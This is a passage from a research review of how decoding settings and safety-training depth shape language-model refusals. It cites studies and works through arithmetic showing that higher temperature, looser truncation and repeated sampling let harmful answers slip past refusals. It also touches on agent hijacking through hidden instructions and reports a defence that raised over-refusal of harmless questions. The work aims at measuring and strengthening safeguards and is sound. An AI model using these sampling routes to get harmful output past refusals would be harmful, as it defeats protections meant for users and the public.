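Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models assigned to successive tokens of refusals and harmful answers. The probabilities rose steeply after the opening, as the theory predicts, but then levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the bound is simply *C*, which rules out very little. A reply also has many more late tokens than early ones, so the smaller gradients from late tokens could still add up. The theory plausibly explains why training would affect the opening most,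 but it does not show how strong the effect should be.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for the same pattern. Early tokens are part of the context for every later one, so the weights that affect them receive training signals from many parts of the loss. The two accounts are compatible, but the one from Lyu and colleagues more directly suggests a remedy, which is to include training cases where the model gives a refusal low probability, because those produce large gradients.

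### Defences that reach further into a reply

Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. During training, they left out the harmful beginning half the time and otherwise made it 1 to 100 tokens long. They also mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers, to keep the model useful.

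After this training, Llama 2 7B diverged much more from its base model at later token positions than before. Given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer to continue, it produced harmful content in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%. Its general quality fell slightly, with its answers to ordinary requests winning 49.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%.

However, the protection weakens as a harmful answer gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that models with this kind of training refused only about 40% of the time when already 500 tokens into a harmful answer. The researchers detected refusals by keyword, so they may have missed some that were worded unusually.

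One defence leaves the model's weights unchanged. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the unfinished reply and adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Safety training teaches models to begin refusals at this marker, so adding it partway through a harmful answer often triggers one. If a refusal appears within 20 tokens, the software stops the original reply. A second version generates no extra text and instead applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the marker. This version stopped nearly 100% of harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens and rarely interrupted harmless ones.

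The classifier worked even for a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse in the first version. So a model can contain information that an answer is harmful and still continue it. This partly supports the training view, because the problem lies in what the model learned to do with that information. But the fix works during generation, so developers can make a model safer without retraining it.

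Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of the training data instead. Their method, Staged-Competence, uses pairs of safe and unsafe replies and begins with the pairs the model already handles well. It ranks the pairs by whether the model's own reply is closer in meaning to the safe reply or the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages, each with harder pairs, and each stage measures progress against the model from the previous one.

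Kumar and colleagues compared Staged-Competence with standard DPO on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, after removing the models' existing safeguards. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the rate of harmful replies was 23.5% with standard DPO and 9.9% with Staged-Competence, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of each token by 3.3 on average, and Staged-Competence lowered it by 9.0. In natural logarithms, this means standard DPO divided a typical token's probability by about 27, and Staged-Competence divided it by about 8,000.

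The figure for standard DPO fits poorly with the strict version of the shallow account, because a 27-fold reduction that far into a reply is substantial, even if it is much smaller than the alternative. Ordinary training may be shallower than it should be but still affect more than the first few words. *SAVeR²* (2026), which describes a training method for reasoning models, likewise reports that KL divergence stays high throughout replies to safety prompts and low on general ones. Shallowness therefore depends on the training method, which developers can change.

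### Whether better training makes refusals stable

Qi and colleagues tested whether refusals survive a change of sampler, since a deeper change to the probabilities does not prove that they do. They sampled replies to harmful requests under many combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p. Before recovery training, the model had given no harmful replies in an ordinary test on their main set of requests. By varying the settings, they obtained harmful content for 54.9% of the requests in that set and 84.3% in a second set. After recovery training, the figures were 11.3% and 1.0%.

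This is the best evidence for the training view, because only the training changed while the samplers stayed the same. The high initial figures are consistent with the small differences Xie and colleagues found, since searching across many samples and settings finds failures that one reply per prompt would miss. But the experiment covered only one model, from 2023, and 11.3% is still far from stable.

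It also leaves open whether depth caused the improvement. Half of the recovery training was plain refusals with no harmful beginning, and extra practice on those could have strengthened the opening too. Lyu and colleagues tested training on plain refusals alone, which did little to help a model already partway into a harmful answer, while recovery examples helped a great deal. Nobody has reported the same comparison for a change of sampler.

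Training that targets the opening of a reply has also produced stable refusals. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to begin each reply with a short assessment of what the user wants, followed by an explicit decision to comply or refuse. The training mostly changed the probabilities around that decision, and its effect faded over the rest of the reply. When Ma and colleagues varied temperature, top-p and top-k, almost none of the trained model's refusals turned into compliance. Training can therefore make refusals stable without strongly affecting the whole reply, and a firm decision at the start may be enough.

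The method also increased over-refusal. With one version of it, the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3 8B. Some of the stability may come from this general caution, since random sampling is less likely to produce a compliant answer when the model gives refusal a high probability.

PreSafe also trains a model to decide early, but harmful replies still became more common as temperature rose. This may be because PreSafe trains the decision into the model's internal state, while Ma and colleagues' models write the decision out and then continue from it. The two studies also used different prompts and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

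A proper test would train one model in two ways, match the two versions on over-refusal and on refusals under greedy decoding, and then vary temperature and truncation separately. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that training largely determines how many harmful answers a sampler can produce. Even models with extra safety training can remain sensitive to temperature.

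## Why a wider candidate set can let unsafe replies through

Training determines how much probability a harmful answer has, but the sampler can start that answer only if its first token is in the candidate set. A truncation rule can therefore block the answer completely by excluding that token, and a higher temperature can bring the token back into the set.

### Two possible first tokens

Suppose that after a harmful request, the first token of the reply opens a refusal with probability 0.96 and an answer with probability 0.04. Real models can be about this one-sided. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports that Llama 3 8B gave "I", which begins "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", an average first-token probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first word on average was "Here", at only 0.26. Probabilities can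 vary between prompts, and "I" can also open an answer, so these figures show only that the example is roughly realistic.

At *T* = 1, sampling without truncation starts an answer 4% of the time. Top-p at 0.95 never does, because the refusal token alone has a probability of at least 0.95. Min-p at 0.1 has a cutoff of 0.096, so it also removes the answer.

At *T* = 2, with temperature applied first, the software in effect takes the square root of each probability, giving 0.98 and 0.20, then rescales these to 0.83 and 0.17. The refusal token's probability is now below 0.95, so top-p keeps both tokens. Min-p also keeps both, because its cutoff falls to 0.083. Under either rule, the chance of starting an answer rises from zero to 17%.

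P-less still removes the answer, because its cutoff is 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72. Top-p also removes it if the software truncates before applying the temperature. These are the chances of starting an answer at four temperatures:

| Rule | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.2 | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 4% | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| Top-p 0.95, temperature first | 0% | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| Min-p 0.1, temperature first | 0% | 0% | 11% | 17% |
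| P-less, temperature first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.95, truncation first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under top-p and min-p, the answer returns suddenly. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), a study of how models get stuck repeating themselves, shows that min-p leaves a single token exactly when the gap between the natural logarithms of the two highest probabilities is more than *T* ln(1/*m*). Here the gap is ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.18 and ln(1/0.1) is 2.30, so the answer enters at *T* = 1.38, where its share jumps from zero to 9%. A similar calculation for top-p shows that the answer enters at *T* = 1.08, where its share jumps to 5%.

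The condition also shows how strongly a model must lean towards refusing for the rule to exclude the answer. With only two tokens, the refusal needs at least these probabilities, measured at *T* = 1:

| Rule, temperature first | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 | 95.0% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 90.9% | 96.9% | 99.0% |

Even at *T* = 2, neither rule therefore lets an unsafe reply through when the model refuses a request with a probability of 99.9%, but one can get through when that probability is 96%. This fits Larsen's finding that a model refused most harmful prompts consistently, while its responses to a smaller, borderline group changed with the random seed. He used no truncation, so his results don't show how a truncation rule would affect that group.

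Below *T* = 1, the leading token needs less of the original probability for top-p to remove every other token. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* calculates that at *T* = 0.7, with top-p at 0.9, it needs 82.3%. Top-p can therefore remove an answer that had as much as 17%.

The same thing happens with harmless text. In Nguyen and colleagues' rainbow example, the probability of "sunlight" under min-p rose from 1.3% at *T* = 1 to 19.1% at *T* = 3. Hewitt and colleagues criticise top-p for removing sensible words when one token dominates. This harms text quality, but after a harmful request it also removes the unsafe answer.

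### Why p-less is less protective in practice

P-less does well in the example only because there are two tokens, so the less likely one can never reach the cutoff. With a full vocabulary, that token can reach it at high temperature, because the many tokens in the tail lower the cutoff.

At *T* = 2 the p-less condition simplifies to

*p*ᵢ ≥ 1 / (Σⱼ √*p*ⱼ)²

where the probabilities are those at *T* = 1. In the two-token case the sum of square roots is 1.18 and the cutoff is 0.72. Now suppose that the two tokens share 99% of the probability in the same proportions, and 50,000 others split the last 1% equally. Each of the others is negligible, but their square roots add up to 22.4. The cutoff falls to 0.0018, far below the answer's 0.0396. P-less then keeps the refusal and the answer, removes everything else, and starts an answer 17% of the time.

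The answer would still pass even if 50,000 tokens equally shared just 0.03% of the probability. Real tails are uneven, which makes the sum of square roots smaller, so the exact tail probability needed will differ from model to model.

The measurements agree with the calculation for the full vocabulary. In tests by Howard and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with p-less sampling kept 99.7% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding on JailbreakBench at *T* = 1, but 92.0% at *T* = 2. They did not record which tokens p-less kept at each step, so the wider candidate set is only an inferred cause of the drop.

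Temperature, by contrast, cannot change the candidate set in top-nσ. At *n* = 1, the rule removes the answer if the standard deviation of the logits is less than 3.18, the gap between the two tokens' logits. If the standard deviation is larger, the rule keeps the answer at every temperature, and raising the temperature to *T* = 2 still increases the answer's share from 4% to 17%.

### When the answer is more likely than the refusal

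A wider candidate set is safer if the probabilities are swapped, so that the model has a 96% chance of starting an answer and a 4% chance of refusing. At *T* = 1, top-p and min-p remove the refusal, so the model always answers instead of refusing 4% of the time, as it would without truncation. At *T* = 2, both rules keep the refusal as a candidate, and the model refuses 17% of the time.

Truncation therefore strengthens whichever reply the model already makes more likely. It is not a safety measure in itself, and its overall effect depends on how the model was trained. Take 100 harmful requests, each of the 96-to-4 kind in one direction or the other:

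| Requests the model leans towards refusing | Answers started, no truncation, *T* = 1 | Top-p 0.95, *T* = 1 | Top-p 0.95, *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 13 | 10 | 24 |
| 10 of 100 | 87 | 90 | 76 |

For the well-trained model in the top row, strict truncation slightly reduces the number of answers, and a high temperature more than doubles it. For the poorly trained model in the bottom row, strict truncation increases the number of answers, and a high temperature reduces it. This would help explain why average refusal rates change less than behaviour on individual prompts, since some refusals disappear while others appear.

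*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports the reversed case in Llama 2 and Vicuna, on prompts written to get past the models' safeguards. In the paper's example, "Sure" had most of the probability, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which commonly open refusals, were still among the top-ranked tokens. The paper's defence raises the probability of such tokens.

Truncation can remove even a high-ranking refusal token. If "Sure" has 96% of the probability, top-p at 0.95 removes "Sorry" even if it ranks second, while top-k with *k* = 10 keeps it. Xu and colleagues worked with models from 2023, and newer ones may distribute probability differently.

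Results from Howard and colleagues suggest that high temperature also brings back refusals in a newer model. Llama 3.1 refused 737 of the 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts under greedy decoding. In one test, the software kept the greedy reply if it detected a refusal and otherwise sampled a new reply at *T* = 2, which raised the average number of refusals to about 757. The extra refusals must have come mainly from the 263 prompts that the model had not refused under greedy decoding, so at least 7% of the samples on those prompts were refusals.

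The same process can reduce over-refusal. Gemma 4 E4B answered 71.0% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts under greedy decoding and 76.6% at *T* = 2.

### Why the first few tokens matter most

The example assumes that the first token settles the whole reply. This is a fair approximation for ordinary chat models, partly because safety training affects the opening most strongly, and partly because the model continues from the tokens the software has already picked.

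Temperature has no effect on how the network processes the prompt. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. For all seven models, when given one prompt that the model refused and one that it did not, the classifier scored the refused prompt higher more than 99% of the time. A sampled reply starts from the same state as a greedy one. The two diverge once the software draws a different token, because the network then has different text to continue.

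Howard and colleagues sampled eight replies to each of the 91 harmful JailbreakBench prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused with a standard opening. At *T* = 2, 57% of the samples repeated the first four tokens of the greedy refusal and 43% departed from them, which is a 13% chance of departing at each token if the chance was the same at all four. The 43% included 24% of all samples that no longer matched any known refusal opening and 19% that still matched one, but with different wording.

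The researchers also examined the network's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many separate features. They selected features that tended to be active before refusals and counted how often each was active over the first four tokens of a reply. One feature near the end of the network was active at 56.1% of these positions when the sample repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26.3% when the sample opened with a differently worded refusal. So the internal signs of refusal were weaker even when the model was still refusing.

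Between *T* = 1 and *T* = 2, the share of positions where the typical refusal feature was active fell by 3.9 percentage points. The share barely changed for comparison features that were active about as often in the selection data, so the drop does not seem to be a general effect of temperature. But this is a correlation in one model. The features may weaken because the words are different, and the experiment does not show that a weaker feature makes the model more likely to answer.

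A reply can also depart from the usual opening and still refuse. Only 6.2% of Qwen2.5's samples at *T* = 2 were coherent non-refusals, so most replies that departed from it must have refused in different words. The two-token example leaves out these refusals, so its 17% is probably too high for a typical prompt of this kind.

Refusals without a standard opening were less stable. Howard and colleagues' software failed to recognise some greedy refusals because they began with unusual wording, such as a comment that the request was unethical. At *T* = 2, between 21% and 40% of the replies sampled for those prompts were no longer refusals, depending on the model, compared with an average of about 8% for all greedy refusals. Unusual wording may be a sign of a borderline request, so this doesn't prove that a standard opening protects the rest of the reply.

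In ordinary models, the first token drawn is also the first token of the text, so it is hard to tell whether early timing or early position matters more. Diffusion language models separate the two because they start with a blank reply and fill it in over many passes, not necessarily from left to right. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, in *Beyond Token Positions*.

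The researchers inserted a short refusal into the blank reply before generation began. For the version of LLaDA without safety training, this cut unsafe replies from 86.3% to 7.7% when the refusal was at the start of the text, and to 41.9% when it was three-quarters of the way through. In another test, they fixed a single refusal word in place once the model predicted it. Doing this in the earliest passes made the base models safer, but doing it after the eighth pass had little effect.

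Wang and colleagues also found a close parallel to the refusal tokens in *SafeDecoding*. Signs of refusal appeared in the predictions during 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, but decoding added a refusal token to the text in only 4% and 2% of them, respectively. In safe answers, the signs lasted roughly three to four times as long and almost always ended up in the text. So a model can give refusal some probability and still produce an unsafe reply because decoding selects something else.

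The first-token approximation works less well for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four such models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts at *T* = 0.6 and top-p 0.95. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought and five final replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain varied much less than replies from different chains, so whether a model would refuse was not fully determined before it began to reason.

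They then examined 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended on the chain of thought. In a small DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, and sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually. A truncation rule can still affect refusals in these models, but through many small choices of wording, none of which is obviously the start of a refusal or an answer.

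### Readable text makes readable failures possible

High temperature can make answers more likely and also make the whole reply unreadable. The long-tailed example shows both effects. With 50,000 unlikely tokens sharing 1% of the probability at *T* = 1, the tail has about 95% of it at *T* = 2. The first token then comes from these sources:

| Rule at *T* = 2, temperature first | Refusal | Answer | Tail |
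|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 94.7% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| P-less | 83% | 17% | 0% |

Top-p starts an answer least often, but only because nearly every token it draws is junk. A refusal is about five times as likely as an answer under all three rules. If the tail were equally heavy at every later step, top-p would draw five sensible tokens in a row less than once in a million attempts.

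Howard and colleagues ran into this problem in their pilot with Llama 3.1, which used top-p at 0.9. At *T* = 2, only about eight of the model's 26,500 replies were readable, too few to show whether it would still refuse.

Llama began producing readable non-refusals after the switch to p-less. P-less and top-p start from the same probabilities, and under top-p the failures would have been hard to spot among garbled text, so this result doesn't show that p-less weakened the refusals more than top-p did. P-less is still riskier in practice at this temperature, because a harmful answer has to be readable to be useful.

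Truncation rules designed to keep text coherent at high temperature can also keep harmful answers. They remove tokens that are unlikely compared with the leading ones, but the first word of a harmful answer may be a sensible continuation. The formulas for min-p, p-less and top-nσ don't take a token's meaning into account.

Truncating before applying temperature, however, should give both readable text and stable refusals whenever the refusal is strong enough to be the only candidate at *T* = 1. This order preserved text quality under min-p and p-less in tests by Roush and colleagues, and it removes the answer in the two-token example. Nobody appears to have measured its effect on refusals.

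### A test that separates truncation from temperature

When the software applies temperature before truncation, an experiment that compares *T* = 1 with *T* = 2 measures the combined effect of changing the candidate set and evening out the probabilities within it.

A test could separate them by choosing the candidate set at one temperature and making the draw at another. For min-p at 0.1, the two-token example predicts these chances of starting an answer:

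| Candidate set chosen at | Draw at *T* = 1 | Draw at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 | 0% | 0% |
| *T* = 2 | 4% | 17% |

In this case, a higher temperature has no effect unless the set also widens. The wider set alone adds 4 percentage points, and evening out the probabilities within it adds another 13. These numbers come from arithmetic, and real replies could differ from them for the reasons given above.

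Roush and colleagues ran most of this experiment to measure text quality, but they did not count refusals. Repeating it with harmful requests would need little new software. Top-k and top-nσ would be useful controls because temperature does not change which tokens they keep. If refusals fell at higher temperature under either rule, the cause must be the changed probabilities of those tokens.

The prompts should include harmless requests and harmful ones that the model answers under greedy decoding. The researchers should score the replies and record the candidate set for at least the first few tokens. Comparing whole replies is not enough, because two replies that differ in one early token continue from different text and have different candidate sets from then on.

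The results would depend heavily on how many requests are close calls. If a model assigns 60% probability to starting a refusal and 40% to starting an answer, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.1 both keep both tokens at *T* = 1. Raising the temperature to *T* = 2 then increases the chance of starting an answer from 40% to 45%, whether truncation comes before or after temperature. The choice between these two rules hardly matters for such requests. P-less would remove the answer in this two-token case, but it would remove the refusal if the probabilities were reversed.

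## How the answer changes when many replies are drawn

Studies that disagree about sampling and refusals often measure different things. Xie and colleagues, who found little change at *T* = 0.7, measured the average reply, while Howard and colleagues' "any of ten" figures measure the worst of ten replies. Both results can hold for the same model, because even a rare failure can be likely to occur at least once when many replies are drawn.

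### The chance of at least one unsafe reply

Let *q* be the probability that a single reply to a given request is unsafe. One reply is safe with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent replies are all safe with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

In the two-token example, untruncated sampling started an answer 4% of the time at *T* = 1 and 17% at *T* = 2. If every such answer is unsafe, the chances grow as follows:

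| Replies drawn | *q* = 4% | *q* = 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 17% |
| 3 | 12% | 43% |
| 10 | 34% | 84% |
| 100 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The higher temperature makes a single reply four times as risky, but it makes little difference when someone draws 100 replies. With that many draws, only a *q* that is extremely small or exactly zero helps.

Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of draws needed for a probability *c* of at least one success: *n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *q*). Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) used this calculation in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* to study how easily models reproduce their training text. Greedy decoding missed one memorised passage because a single correct token ranked second, but top-k sampling reproduced the passage 16.2% of the time, so 17 draws give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The researchers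 also drew 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula.

The formula applies to one request at a time, so an average over many requests cannot simply replace *q*. Suppose replies to 100 harmful requests are unsafe 4% of the time on average. If *q* is 4% for every request, drawing ten replies to each will produce an unsafe reply to about 34 of them. If *q* is 50% for eight requests and zero for the rest, only eight will get one, and more draws will not raise that number. Real failures do cluster. In Larsen's data, only 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and prompt produced any full answer in twenty replies, but about half of those produced at least ten.

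A company should expect the total number of unsafe replies to equal the number of requests multiplied by the average *q*, regardless of how the failures cluster. But the chance that one persistent user gets an unsafe reply to a particular request depends on that request's own *q* and the number of attempts.

### Ten thousand replies per request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took repeated sampling much further. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 plainly worded harmful queries from StrongREJECT and drew 10,000 replies to each at *T* = 1. A judging model scored every reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table gives the percentage of queries with at least one harmful reply:

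| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

For Llama 3.1, the count rises from 5 queries to about 232. The comparison changes both the number of replies and the decoding method, so the rise does not mean that a typical reply at *T* = 1 is much less safe than a greedy one.

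The number of draws can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5 when the researchers drew few replies, but to more queries after about 1,000 draws each.

Judging errors accumulate just as real failures do. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, 63% of queries would have at least one reply flagged as harmful after 10,000 draws, even if the model never failed. Olmo's figure of only 17.9% suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies. An error rate of 2 in 100,000, the same for every query, would be enough to produce the whole figure. The judge may have made more mistakes with other models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judging models are fallible, and the highest figures in the table need the most caution.

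### Estimating rare failures with fewer draws

Drawing 10,000 replies to 313 queries means generating and judging more than three million replies per model. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw replies from a second model that gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply to correct for the difference. The estimate from *k* replies is

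*q̂* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) · *P*(*x*ᵢ) / *R*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *P*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the tested model assigns to reply *x*ᵢ, *R*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the second model assigns to it, and *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose only one reply is harmful, and its probability is 1 in 10,000 under the tested model and 20% under the second. Its weight is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 draws from the second model will be harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. With 500 draws from the tested model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

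The estimate is right on average if the second model can produce every reply the tested model can, but it becomes noisy if the two models differ too much. Angell and colleagues found that the estimate generally agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They left out queries for which direct sampling had found no harmful reply, so the comparison does not check the method on the rarest failures. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

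Estimates that needed less compute made it possible to test how much wording matters. Another language model wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 of the queries, without trying to get past any safeguard. The rewording often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Llama 3.1, the estimate was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the riskiest rewording. Sampling thousands of replies to one wording may therefore reveal little about what happens when many users ask for the same thing in their own words.

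The repeated-draw formula has a counterpart for new wordings. If a share *F* of queries has a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds that level is 1 − *F*^*n*. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of the reworded queries and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% fairly accurately.

### How many replies a safety test needs

Larsen compared samples at a fixed temperature and also pooled all twenty replies to each prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of the twenty 92.5% of the time. The match rate rose to 95.1% with three replies and 97.8% with ten. He recommends drawing at least three replies per prompt, although at *T* = 1.0 three replies matched the majority of five only 94.8% of the time.

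Labelling a prompt by the majority of its replies suits a test of typical behaviour, but it hides rare failures. If each reply independently has a 17% chance of being unsafe, the chance that most of three replies are unsafe is 8%, and it shrinks as more replies are drawn. The chance that at least one is unsafe is 43% for three replies and rises towards 100% as more are drawn.

A test for rare failures needs to record every unsafe reply and to state what a clean result can rule out. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. After *n* replies with no harmful one, the upper end of the 95% interval for *q* is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*):

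| Replies, none harmful | Upper limit for *q* |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% |

Three safe replies to a prompt don't rule out a high rate of unsafe ones. To bring the upper limit on that rate below 1%, a tester needs 368 replies, all of them safe. Few developers could draw that many for every prompt in a benchmark, so it makes sense to decide first how rare a failure the test must detect.

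NIST, the US standards agency, gives similar but less specific advice based on tests of agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of an AI agent. It suggests that measuring success over several attempts may give more realistic results than measuring it on a single attempt.

### Searching instead of sampling

Most random draws show typical behaviour. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose searching directly for unusual behaviour. They study agents that use tools, where a single bad action can delete data or send money to the wrong account.

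An agent's run alternates between text from the model and results from tools. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, under a stated decoding rule. Ideally, the tester would list every run above a probability threshold and label each one safe or unsafe.

A fixed threshold would not work, because long runs are always improbable. If every token has a probability of 90%, a run of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and a run of 100 tokens has 0.003%. Lin and colleagues therefore set the threshold for a run of *n* tokens at ε*L*ₙ, where *L*ₙ is the average probability of the first *n* tokens of a typical run and ε is a small fraction that the tester chooses. The safety score is the total probability of the safe runs above the threshold, divided by the total probability of all runs above it. If three runs are above the threshold, with probabilities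 of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, and only the last is unsafe, the score is 0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94. With a greedy test, the tester would probably have seen only a safe result.

The score depends on the decoding settings as well as the model, because changing the truncation rule changes which runs are possible and how likely each one is. Lin and colleagues tested four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on 72 tasks, using each model's default top-p or top-k settings. On tasks that all four models had handled safely under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.88. The search took two to six minutes per task on average.

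The method has two weaknesses. The definition weights runs by probability, but the account of the experiments describes the score as the fraction of explored runs that were safe. If the researchers did not weight the runs, a search that favours unsafe branches would make agents look worse than they are. The threshold can also hide a risk spread over many runs. Ten thousand unsafe runs, each with a probability of one in a million, have a combined probability of 1%, yet every one could fall below the threshold.

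### Whether truncation can cap the risk

Without truncation, every possible reply will eventually appear if someone draws enough, whatever the temperature. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* proves the equivalent result for repetition. Temperature alone never forces a model to stay in a loop, but top-p and min-p can, by leaving only one candidate at each step. They could force a refusal in the same way. If truncation makes *q* exactly zero, the chance of an unsafe reply is zero for any number of draws. Top-p at 0.95 makes *q* zero in the two-token example at *T* = 1.

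For a real model, the condition is much harder to meet. A reply becomes impossible if the rule excludes any one of its tokens, but *q* is zero only if every unsafe reply contains an excluded token. Blocking the usual first word of an answer is not enough if the model can start differently, or open with a refusal and then help. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that top-k gives most sequences a probability of zero. Even so, top-k with *k* = 10 leaves 10²⁰ possible replies of twenty tokens.

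The closest test of many draws under different truncation settings comes from work on "unlearning", which trains a model to forget chosen facts. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked small Llama models about invented authors the models were supposed to have forgotten. They drew 200 replies per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* replies revealed the answer, for *k* up to 128. With top-p at 0.2, this chance hardly grew with *k*, even at *T* = 1. Without truncation it rose steeply, for example from 21% for one reply to 75% for 128 under one unlearning method.

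Much of that increase probably came from guessing, since a comparison model that had never seen the facts went from 17% to 62%. Top-p still has a clear effect, but a setting of 0.2 is close to greedy decoding. It limits the risk by removing most of the variety, and if greedy decoding fails on a prompt, nearly every draw would fail the same way.

The best comparison of truncation rules on harmful requests is in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025), which used an earlier version of the agent method to search for harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B to 128 prompts. A reply counted only if it was at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical reply of the same length. The search found such a reply for 24% of prompts under the model's default top-p setting and for over 90% under every top-k setting tested, probably because top-p removes the alternatives to a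 near-certain refusal and top-k does not.

The true gap may be smaller. Under the default setting, about 70% of the searches reached their ten-minute limit without an answer, and only 8 of the 128 prompts had a complete search that found nothing. The share of prompts with a harmful reply above the threshold could therefore be from 24% to 94%. The results also show only whether such a reply exists, so a typical top-k reply could still be safe.

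Nazeri and colleagues show how small the remaining risk can be. They search for harmful replies and add up the probabilities of those they find, which gives a guaranteed minimum for *q*. In one test of Llama 3.2 3B at *T* = 1, ordinary sampling produced no harmful replies, but the search showed that *q* was at least 4 in 10 million under top-k with *k* = 10 and with *k* = 20. If *q* were no higher than that, it would take more than two million draws on average to get a harmful reply. These minimums cannot be used to rank the settings, because they depend on which harmful replies the search found. The check for harm only looked for words on a short list, so some of the replies it flagged may have been harmless.

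Training may prevent harmful replies that truncation still allows. Lin and colleagues' 2025 study also tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to stay safe while the trainer disturbs its internal activity. The search found no harmful replies under the default setting and harmful replies for only 3 of the 128 prompts under top-k.

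## Contrastive decoding and other methods that push a model towards refusal

Truncation strengthens a refusal only when the model is already likely to refuse. Several defences change the tokens' scores instead. They compare two sets of scores, from two models or from one model under two sets of instructions, and use the difference to make refusals more likely. This technique was originally developed to improve the prose that models generate.

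### Subtracting a weaker model's scores

Small language models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, reasoned that a word is probably a good choice if a large model gives it much more probability than a small one does. They score each token by

score = ln *p*ᵢ − ln *a*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the token's probability under a large "expert" model and *a*ᵢ its probability under a small "amateur". In one pairing, the expert had 13 billion parameters and the amateur 125 million. The software searches for the text with the highest total score and makes no random draws.

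Only tokens with at least a tenth of the expert's top probability can compete, which is the rule later called min-p, with *m* = 0.1. A made-up example with three tokens shows why the method needs this cutoff. Suppose a biography has just named someone's birthplace, and the next token could repeat the place, give the year of birth, or be a stray piece of computer code:

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Score |
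|---|---|---|---|
| Place name again | 0.600 | 0.80000 | −0.29 |
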